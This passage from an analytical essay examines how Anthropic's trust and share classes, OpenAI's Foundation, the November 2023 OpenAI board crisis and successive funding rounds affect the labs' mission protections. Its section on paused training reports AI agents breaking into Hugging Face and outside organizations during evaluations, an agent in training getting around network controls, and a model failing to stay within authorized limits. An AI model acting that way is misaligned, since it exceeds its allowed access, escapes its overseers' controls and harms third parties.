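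The effect of Class F on the override depends on whether its votes count towards the 85%. If they do, all the other shareholders together have only 49.9%, so investors who could once have used the override by themselves would need Founder LLC's support. Even with that support, they would need another 34.9% of the total vote, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders' own Class A shares would provide some of that.

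If only Class A shares count, the founders' 13% is just short of blocking an override, which takes more than 15%, so they would need only a few more shareholders on their side. A public listing makes 85% harder to reach, because when the threshold is based on all outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting "no." Before the IPO, a small group of large investors could have negotiated with each other. Afterwards, they would also have to win over many small shareholders, some of whom don't vote.

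According to Mowshowitz, the October prospectus lets the founders and employees override the trust if they act together. Class E stock would be a natural way to arrange this, since all it gives employees is a vote on certain limited matters. If he is right, public investors may pose little danger to the trust, but the executives it is supposed to oversee can override it with their employees' help.

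That help might not be hard to get. OpenAI's employees supported Sam Altman against the nonprofit board in November 2023, when many of them had valuable shares at stake. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But their consent is a weaker safeguard than the trustees' consent, because trustees have no shares and don't report to the chief executive.

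Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. According to the Reuters report, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. This protection is limited because the new holder could choose most of the directors, who would have wide discretion over how to balance the mission against profit.

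### What ends the founders' control

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The founders' Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC, so at least five have to leave first.

Control can become very concentrated before then. Each continuing founder has one vote, so if three remain and a simple majority still decides, two people can direct 50.1% of the general vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can also give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. The founders can therefore honor their pledge to donate 80% of their equity without giving up power.

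When Class F ends, Class A shareholders will have all of the general vote instead of 49.9%. They will elect the directors that the trust doesn't choose, and a majority of them will be able to approve charter amendments that the board proposes. Dilution will then matter again. An investor who bought heavily in earlier rounds, but had almost no influence while the founders were there, could become one of the most powerful voters.

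The trust will also become more important without a founder bloc beside it, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The directors' three-year terms, which begin at the same time, will slow any shareholders who want to replace the rest of the board. But if the agreement still lets a supermajority of shareholders end the trust, the founders' departure will remove the largest obstacle to doing so.

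Anthropic's current protection from investors therefore depends partly on the founders staying. They could leave for reasons unrelated to money, such as retirement, a disagreement or a new company, and each departure would bring the end of Class F closer. A funding crisis could hasten that end by driving several of them away.

### The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the board

OpenAI has a simpler arrangement. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, through its special class of stock. It doesn't need a majority of the other shares to do this, and no formula has to adjust its votes when the company sells more shares.

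The Foundation owned about 26% of the company when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The March 2026 funding round was worth about 14% of OpenAI's valuation, so if nothing else had changed, it would have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%. The Foundation's share of any profits would have fallen accordingly, but its power to appoint the board would have stayed the same, as it would even if the stake fell to 5%.

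Delaware's class-vote rule protects this right as it protects Anthropic's trust. The company can't amend its charter to weaken the Foundation's special shares unless the Foundation agrees. The right is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because the Foundation chooses the whole board without sharing that choice with founders or investors.

The weak point is who makes the Foundation's decisions. At the time of the reorganization, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee.

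Suppose the company's directors want to release a profitable model that the Foundation ought to stop. With this overlap, nearly all the people who would have to object have already taken part in the company's decision. Their legal duties differ between the two roles, but their information, colleagues and reputations are the same. They are also unlikely to use the Foundation's power to remove directors, because they would be removing themselves.

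Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. Foundation directors who attend the company's board meetings know much more about its plans than outsiders, and they can object before a decision is final. The boards could also separate later without changing the charter. But a nonprofit board is a poor check on a company that most of its members also run, even though no investor can outvote the board.

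Anthropic's trustees are more separate, since none of the four serving in October 2026 was a company director. They have to rely on what the company tells them, though the charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### Protection from investors or control by insiders

Legal scholars disagree about whether fixed voting rights are good for a company, and their arguments support two different views of Anthropic's structure.

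In favor of founder control, Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016) argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that founders value it because it lets them pursue a strategy that investors can't yet judge. If investors could remove founders whenever they doubted the strategy, many such strategies would end before anyone could tell whether they worked. The paper is about business strategies, but delaying a model for safety reasons raises a similar problem. Shareholders can see the lost revenue at once but may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm.

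On this view, the trust protects the mission by choosing most of the directors, and the founders protect it because they can defeat a hostile shareholder proposal. As long as the trust's directors are a majority and act independently, neither the trust nor the founders can change the charter without the other, so an investor who wants to loosen the company's mission has to persuade both.

Critics object that founders may end up controlling a company while owning little of it. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2019) argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that people who control a company with a small stake bear only a small part of the losses when they run it badly. Their personal benefits from control stay the same, so their incentives get worse as they sell their shares.

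Anthropic's founders could fit this description unusually well. They own about 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares as promised, they will hold about 2% of its value but still control 50.1% of the general vote. If they give away 98%, the limit Lichtenberg mentions, they will hold about 0.2% of its value.

Founders who own little of a company with a mission have less to lose from mistakes, but they also have less to gain from unsafe but profitable decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument therefore gives outside investors a good reason to worry, but less reason to expect that founders will choose profit over safety. The greater danger for the mission may be that founders sincerely believe their company has to win the race, and that nobody can stop them if they are wrong.

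The trust is the obvious body to stop the founders, but its ability to do so is where the critical view is strongest. A vacant seat, a consent requirement for the seventh director, or an override by founders and employees would each leave the trust less able to act against the founders than its formal majority suggests. None of these would give investors power, so a structure can strongly resist the capital ratchet and still be a weak mission lock.

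Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry more about guardians with too much freedom, and there are few successful examples to reassure them. According to Fortune (2026), only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever let mission guardians override investors in a for-profit structure. From this perspective, a shareholder override is a useful protection against bad trustees, but someone who fears investors more than trustees would see it as a weakness in the mission lock.

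Evidence from companies with unequal voting rights is inconclusive. Jay Ritter's data, cited by Lichtenberg, show that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not be bad for investors, though the gap may partly reflect the fact that founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes. Share prices are also a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises to the public.

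Investors also sometimes push a company to be more careful. In August 2026 Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through high-vote shares, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Anthropic's founders could defeat a shareholder proposal for stricter safety rules as easily as one for looser rules.

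Shareholders who lose a vote can still go to court. Delaware lets the holders of 2% of a PBC's shares sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. At a listed PBC, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost around $30 billion. The listing gave far more people the right to sue, including people who think Anthropic is too careless about safety. Such cases would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

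## Pressure on a lab that needs no votes

Fixed voting rights stop investors from outvoting the people who hold a mission lock, but others can still withdraw the money, computers or staff that the lab runs on. If the threat is serious enough, the holders may decide not to use their powers, and the lock will then fail to protect the mission even though it remains in the charter. This could happen without anyone asking for a concession in a funding round.

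OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the main evidence that this can happen, but it is easy to misread because investors, employees and directors all contributed to the outcome.

### Five days in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and a majority could remove any director without notice. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat.

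Sutskever had prepared a report for other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing safe AI. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026), which covers the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

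By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ the people leaving OpenAI. Another possible option for OpenAI was a merger with Anthropic, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge. The merger never happened, though Drew reports that Sutskever later told lawyers Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement" about it.

On Sunday the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive instead of bringing Altman back. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reversed its decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, which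 left three directors holding out.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley left, while D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

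### When a threat is enough

The directors could give in without caring about anyone's profits. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever said he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

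A simple version of that calculation shows why the offer mattered. Suppose the directors think OpenAI is worth 100 to the mission under a new chief executive, 60 if Altman returns, and only 10 if most of the staff leave for Microsoft. If q is the probability that they leave, standing firm is worth

100(1 − q) + 10q = 100 − 90q.

This is more than 60 only if q is below about 44%. More generally, if N is the lab's value to the mission under new leadership, A its value if the old leader returns, and D its value if the staff leave, the board should stand firm only when

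q < (N − A)/(N − D).

Anything that raises q past this limit defeats the board, even if nobody resigns. Toner said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which in these terms means it raised q.

The limit depends on how bad the directors think the alternative is. If they put the lab's value under Altman at 20 instead of 60, they should stand firm until q reaches 89%. A mission lock under this pressure can therefore still work in an emergency but be unusable for serious, less urgent problems. The people who hold it may not be able to tell which situation they face, because they have to judge a model's dangers or an executive's honesty from incomplete evidence.

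### What Microsoft and the other investors could do

Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of the money it had promised OpenAI, according to a Semafor report cited in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022. By late 2023 it was taking in about $80 million a month, but its costs were rising quickly, and Kahn doubted that it could keep operating without regular payments from Microsoft.

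OpenAI also trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. It could not easily move them, partly because chips were scarce worldwide. It had also agreed not to take its technology to the few other cloud companies large enough to train such models, as Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* explains. Kahn argued that Nadella could threaten to cut off computing power and hold back the next payment. OpenAI might have had a good case in court, but its business would have suffered long before a judgment.

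Kahn was describing what Microsoft could do, but carrying out the threat would have hurt Microsoft too, because its own products relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Its licence to OpenAI's technology protected Microsoft. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", according to Business Insider. With the licence and most of the researchers, Microsoft could have carried on much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI, while the nonprofit had no comparable substitute for Microsoft.

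The job offer therefore gave Microsoft better leverage than cutting off OpenAI's computing power would have. The offer didn't break Microsoft's promise to supply that computing power, it kept the researchers away from Microsoft's competitors, and Nadella could present it as a rescue. He testified that he wanted to prevent a mass departure that would hurt both companies. But the South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that, according to people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, the company also wanted the board to resign and OpenAI's governance to change.

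The venture investors had much less power. Beltran (2023) reported that some considered suing the board because they feared their investment would become worthless. Their case would have been difficult because the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase profits for them. Their best source of leverage was a planned purchase of shares from OpenAI's employees.

### The pending share sale

Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a group that planned to buy up to $1 billion of existing OpenAI shares at an $86 billion valuation. These were technically rights to a share of the profits, because OpenAI did not then issue ordinary stock. The money would have gone to the people who sold, so none of it would have paid for computers. If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average.

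The dismissal put this money at risk. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the deal to fail or the price to drop. The deal looked safer by that night, when staff were working to bring Altman back. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track after he returned.

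An investor with no vote at OpenAI could thus make the board's decision very expensive for nearly everyone who worked there. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on "amoral drift" attributes this kind of leverage to employees who own shares.

The sale was due to close as early as the following month. If the board had waited until employees were paid, investors could no longer have cancelled the sale. Employees would still have owned other shares, but they would have had less to lose when the board acted.

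### The staff's reasons

Money explains only part of the revolt. The Decoder (2023) reported that employees wrote that the board had given them no clear explanation for Altman's dismissal. Many were loyal to him, and others may have signed the letter because they expected the company to collapse if they didn't. Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they failed to support him. Although 97% of the staff signed, we can't tell from the letter how many had each motive.

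DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying interviews by Business Insider, found little enthusiasm among OpenAI employees for working at Microsoft. They considered it slow and bureaucratic, and they stood to lose money by moving. Their threat to leave for Microsoft may therefore have been partly a bluff, but the directors could not safely test it because the staff might have left by the time they found out.

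Microsoft and the staff probably needed each other. Employees could have resigned one at a time and scattered among several labs without Microsoft, but they would have found it much harder to continue the same research together within days. If the staff had not revolted, Microsoft would have had to either accept the new chief executive or damage a company its own products relied on.

Microsoft's part fits the capital ratchet argument well, because OpenAI's need for compute gave Microsoft influence that appeared in no charter. The staff's part fits less well, because a lab that paid for all its own computers would still need its researchers and would probably still give them shares.

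### How the board handled it

The directors also made their decision harder to defend. After the crisis, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board had acted hastily, without warning important partners, completing a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

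WilmerHale also concluded that the decision came from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. If that is right, the crisis was not a case of investors preventing a nonprofit from stopping a dangerous model. However, Sutskever's report had mentioned safe development, and directors who think a chief executive misleads them will also doubt what he says about safety. The committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board formed through Altman's return, so it had reasons to prefer an explanation about personalities. But the review also found that the old directors had been entitled to dismiss him, which did not favor Altman.

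A better-prepared board would have had a better chance. It could have lined up a permanent successor, explained itself to the staff, and spoken to Microsoft beforehand. Nadella said the directors never gave him a straight answer about their reasons. But preparation would not have given OpenAI a second cloud supplier that weekend. The board's mistakes help explain why it lost so quickly, and they make it impossible to know whether a careful board would have won.

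### Choosing the new directors

The pressure had a more lasting effect through the choice of new directors. During the negotiations, Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about candidates. He opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

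Microsoft, a supplier with no vote, helped to shape the board that held OpenAI's mission lock. Nadella said that OpenAI could have ignored him, and Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their replacements, but both statements are compatible with Microsoft having had a great deal of influence. Nadella said the people he suggested were mostly general business leaders and that he "didn't think the challenge was safety."

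In this respect, the crisis worked more like a ratchet than a single failed decision would. Directors who back down but keep their seats can stand firm the next time. The directors who resigned lost that chance, and their successors know what happened to them.

### What a supplier without a vote can do

Strategic investors that sell chips or cloud capacity have leverage that a pension fund lacks. They can deliver late, give a rival the newest chips first, or charge more when a contract is renewed. Each is easier than withholding capacity altogether, and a lab may find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate.

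Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk. If a supplier provides a fraction a of a lab's compute, and the lab needs m months to replace it, losing that supplier means losing about a × m months of computing. If replacement takes six months, a lab with only one supplier would lose six months of computing, while a lab with four equal suppliers would lose one and a half months from losing one of them.

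OpenAI is less exposed to pressure from Microsoft than it was in 2023. GeekWire reported in 2026 that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud provider. Such concessions can evidently be reversed, although OpenAI now has very large commitments to its suppliers.

Anthropic buys computing from many companies, but this protects it less than one might expect. Its rent to SpaceXAI at full capacity would come to about $31 billion between December 2026 and September 2027, or 44% of what Anthropic has contracted to pay all suppliers in the twelve months from October. If spending roughly tracks capacity and finding a replacement again takes six months, losing SpaceXAI would deprive Anthropic of more than two and a half months of computing. SpaceX is also not an ideal supplier because it owns a competing lab and would gain from Anthropic's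 failure, though a contract limits what it can do.

The suppliers need the labs too. Working for OpenAI helped Microsoft's Azure cloud business grow, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the Google, Microsoft or Meta*. In recorded testimony described by Quartz (2026), an executive put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. That total looks out of date, since OpenAI's reported accounts imply that it paid Microsoft considerably more in 2025 alone. A cloud company that cut off such a customer would have to find others to use a large amount of data-centre capacity.

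This protects a lab less when chips are scarce, because a supplier can quickly rent the same machines to someone else. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that its suppliers could have found other customers. If demand for AI fell, suppliers would have more reason to accommodate a paying lab, though the lab might have trouble paying.

A cloud company generally gains when a lab trains more models, so it has some reason to dislike a mission lock that slows development. But if the lab has promised to pay for most of its capacity even if that capacity goes unused, a pause costs the supplier little. Fixed contracts therefore make a pause harder on the lab but give the supplier less reason to object. A supplier with its own AI models, such as Google, might be content to see Anthropic slow down.

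### Whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic

Anthropic's general counsel said in 2023 that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust would have to act through the directors it elects, and that slower process would give the founders and staff more time to organize. If researchers threatened to leave with a dismissed chief executive, the trustees would face the same choice as OpenAI's board.

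Since the listing, employees can sell their shares on the stock market, so investors can no longer put pressure on the company by cancelling a private share sale that employees are counting on. But every employee can now watch the price fall within minutes of an unpopular decision. Several suppliers also hold non-voting shares in Anthropic after the private placement, so if the company did badly, they could lose money both as suppliers and as shareholders.

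### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A lab can also give way to pressure by changing its promises, without any public fight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to handle the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

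The pledge was a company policy, so Anthropic could change it without amending the charter. Whether the change counts as a concession depends on whether Anthropic made it to raise money.

Anthropic justified the new policy by arguing that if a careful lab stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will build the most advanced models, and the careful lab will lose its influence over the industry's behavior. The policy's exception fits this reasoning, since a lab with a large lead can stop for a while without being overtaken.

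Toner and McCauley had predicted something similar in a 2024 article quoted by TIME, warning that labs' voluntary rules would prove unenforceable "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives." On this view, a promise to pause matters most when the race is close, which is the situation for which Anthropic withdrew its promise.

Anthropic's finances don't suggest that investors forced the change. The company entered 2026 with savings of about two and a half times its 2025 operating loss, and investors soon added far more. A lab in this position can turn away an investor who objects to its safety policy. No investor is publicly known to have asked for the change.

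The timing doesn't rule out a quieter influence from investors. Anthropic was raising enormous sums in the same half-year, and its managers knew they would want more. They also knew, without being told, that an open-ended pause would worry investors. Amodei had conceded this kind of "soft power" in his memo about Gulf money, and it would leave little evidence.

The pledge had also become much more expensive to keep. Anthropic took in about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, up from about $0.2 billion a month in the same period of 2025, and a pause would not have suspended its compute contracts. A company could abandon such a promise because it has more to lose by keeping it, even if it never needs another investor.

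Competition is the best-supported explanation, but it also depends on capital. Anthropic's rivals can keep competing because investors or profitable parent companies pay for their computers. Capital may therefore weaken a lab's commitments through its competitors' funding rounds as well as its own, and neither retained earnings nor a well-drafted charter would protect the lab from that competitive pressure.

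### Paused training and a shelved model

Both labs slowed some of their work later in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training got around the company's network controls.

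After its models breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

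These decisions cost money, though probably not much by the companies' standards. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was about $770 million a week. If it had left a fifth of its machines idle for three weeks, it would have wasted around $460 million. But it was short of capacity for customers, so it may have been able to use some of those machines to serve them.

A delayed release can cost more. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue run rate was roughly $12 billion below its internal outlook. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have closed the whole gap, shelving it cost OpenAI about $1 billion a month in revenue. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because much of the shortfall reportedly came from the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

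OpenAI's fundraising could have suffered too. The cut in its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion cost existing shareholders about $2.4 billion on a $20 billion round (20 × (1.4/1.25 − 1)). OpenAI could afford that loss even if the safety problems caused the entire fall, which nobody has shown.

The pauses do count against the strongest claims about capital. Despite its large funding gap, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models and held back a product shortly before it closed part of a funding round. Investors evidently can't force a lab to release whatever it has built.

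These pauses are weaker evidence that the labs would sacrifice profit for their missions. Agents that break into other companies' systems expose a lab to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers, so an ordinary company might well have stopped too. Executives also announced the pauses themselves, and a pause that management wants doesn't show whether the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust could impose one that management opposed.

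A more revealing case would be a model that works well and has caused no public incident, while a competitor already sells something similar. If a lab gave up months of sales by holding that model back over a risk outsiders could not see, the decision would be hard to explain by self-interest.

### The postponed listing and Amodei's promise

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a possible IPO, but Estrada reports that by September Altman thought it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He wanted to work on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments, and the listing could now come in 2027 or later.

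Safety may have been a sincere reason for delaying the IPO, but the delay also suited OpenAI, because a prospectus would have exposed its losses to closer inspection while its agents' behaviour was in the news. OpenAI didn't urgently need public investors' money, so the delay doesn't show what it would do if it did. Staying private also keeps OpenAI dependent on a smaller number of large investors, who can negotiate terms that buyers in an IPO can't.

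Anthropic, by contrast, chose to list its shares. On the day they began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in the statement carried by Hindustan Times. He added that the company's stronger finances increased its resolve.

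He has a reasonable case about the finances. If a long delay cost Anthropic 25% of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose about $17 billion over a year, or 7% of the roughly $237 billion it had after its share sales. It could keep paying its suppliers through such a delay without raising more money from investors, so a shortage of cash would be a weak justification for rushing out a model in the next year or two.

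But the promise is a statement by a chief executive, and he or his successor can abandon it as easily as the company dropped its earlier pledge. It is also hard to reconcile with the policy in force since February, because the policy makes an exception for a lab whose rivals are close behind and Amodei made none. The two would conflict if Anthropic had doubts about a new model while a competitor was about to release an equally capable one. Anthropic has not yet publicly faced that choice since its listing.

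## What happened to OpenAI's protections as it raised money

People who believe in the capital ratchet cite OpenAI more than any other lab. The table shows the money OpenAI raised and the protections in force at each step. A dash means OpenAI announced no valuation.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Main funders | Condition on structure | Mission protection before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
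| From 2015 | $137 million in cash | – | Donors, including Elon Musk ($38 million) | None known | A nonprofit with no investors throughout |
| March 2019 | Over $100 million | – | Khosla Ventures, Reid Hoffman's foundation | Investors accept nonprofit control and capped returns | Before: no investors. After: the nonprofit controls a company whose first investors can earn at most 100 times their money |
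| July 2019 | $1 billion | – | Microsoft | None known beyond a cap | Nonprofit control unchanged |
| By 2024 | Over $12 billion more | – | Microsoft | None known | Nonprofit control unchanged, but heavy reliance on one supplier |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia | The money becomes debt unless OpenAI restructures within two years | Caps and nonprofit control remain for the time being |
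| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank and co-investors | SoftBank pays $10 billion less unless OpenAI changes how it divides its profits | Caps and nonprofit control remain until October |
| October 2025 | None (a reorganization) | $500 billion | – | Two attorneys general require nonprofit control | Before: caps and nonprofit control. After: no caps, and a nonprofit that owns 26% and appoints the board |
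| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | SoftBank ($30 billion) and others | None known | Same right to appoint the board, with a stake of about 22% |
| November 2026 | $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Investors from the United Arab Emirates and others | None reported | No reported change |

Investors gained much larger claims on OpenAI's profits over these years, but the nonprofit never lost its power to choose who runs the company. It came close in December 2024, when its board proposed giving up that power.

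### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI turned down a bid for control when it had very little money. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take it over, either by holding a majority stake in a new for-profit company or by folding it into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that February. He had supplied more than a quarter of OpenAI's cash donations, so by refusing they risked losing a major donor.

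A year later OpenAI sold a share of its future profits instead. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that suited both its mission and its investors. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but answered to the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

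OpenAI's managers designed this structure to attract investors, and no public document shows an investor asking for more. The nonprofit gave up cash-flow rights but no control rights. OpenAI cited the cost of compute as its reason at the time, years before it had to defend itself in a lawsuit, so this step is good evidence for the argument's first two premises.

Taking on investors soon changed what OpenAI did. In 2019 it planned to develop new technology rather than commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI later wrote that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before AGI to raise more capital, "so we built our first product." This change happened without anyone amending a charter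 or replacing a director. Such influence is usually hard to document, but in this case OpenAI itself named fundraising as the cause.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if licensing it went against the mission. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) reports that Microsoft had rights to up to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment.

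### Why the profit cap was hard to keep

OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower caps as its prospects improved. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now." This looks like the opposite of a ratchet, because OpenAI was getting better terms for its mission as its position strengthened.

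But a lower multiple isn't necessarily a stricter cap. Ignoring dilution, an investor reaches a cap of m times when the company is worth m times what it was when they invested. A 100-times cap on an investment made at a $2 billion valuation takes effect at $200 billion, while an 8-times cap on one made at $30 billion takes effect at $240 billion. Whether or not the early changes made the caps stricter, the caps later loosened. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the original 100-times cap rise.

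By 2025, a single-digit cap would have mattered a great deal to a large investor. Microsoft's 27% of the reorganized company was worth about $135 billion, almost ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested. Microsoft's actual cap is not public. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, puts it at 100 times its investment, but Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI had said later investors would get different caps.

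A lab can compensate investors for a mission lock by selling them more shares for the same money, but this doesn't work with a profit cap. If an investor puts in $100 and the cap is five times the investment, they can receive at most $500. Twice as many shares would only get them to $500 sooner. Once investors expect to reach the cap, OpenAI can satisfy them only by raising or removing it.

This may explain why OpenAI promised investors so much in October 2024 when it was raising only about 4% of its valuation. A fivefold cap on an investment made at $157 billion would have taken effect at a valuation of roughly $1.1 trillion, allowing for dilution in the two large rounds that followed, and OpenAI passed that value within about two years. A general shortage of pledgeable income would be a poor explanation for such a large promise, because the round was so small.

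### Funding that depended on a new structure

Feldman and colleagues relay a New York Times report that the money from the $6.6 billion round, led by Thrive Capital according to Quartz, would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. OpenAI later confirmed much of this in a court filing, which Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) quote in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter opposing the restructuring. OpenAI said investors had insisted on terms that would free them from some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if the company failed "to simplify its capital structure."

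SoftBank's description of its own conditions is better evidence than OpenAI's account, because OpenAI was defending its plans in court and had a reason to blame investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the full second payment depends on OpenAI completing a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall," usually by the end of 2025. A waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid, in what order and how much. The published condition concerned cash-flow rights and did not mention who would appoint the board.

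These terms put pressure on OpenAI. If it had missed both deadlines, it could have owed the 2024 investors $6.6 billion plus interest and lost $10 billion from SoftBank. Together, these amounts equal about four-fifths of its 2025 operating loss.

SoftBank's final payment suggests that investors cared mainly about the money. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to remove the caps but leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the change in October. SoftBank then paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The nonprofit still chose every director at that point. The complete contract isn't public, so SoftBank may have given up a private demand about control, but there is no sign that it made one.

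In February 2026 SoftBank also agreed to invest another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions," according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It split this money into payments too, and borrowed $10 billion for the one due in July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The payments no longer depended on a new structure. A defender of the capital ratchet could reply that investors had already obtained the change they most wanted.

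The plan to end nonprofit control is harder to trace to investors. Under the December 2024 proposal, the new PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued for this change partly because its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, but it named no investor who had made the change a condition of investing.

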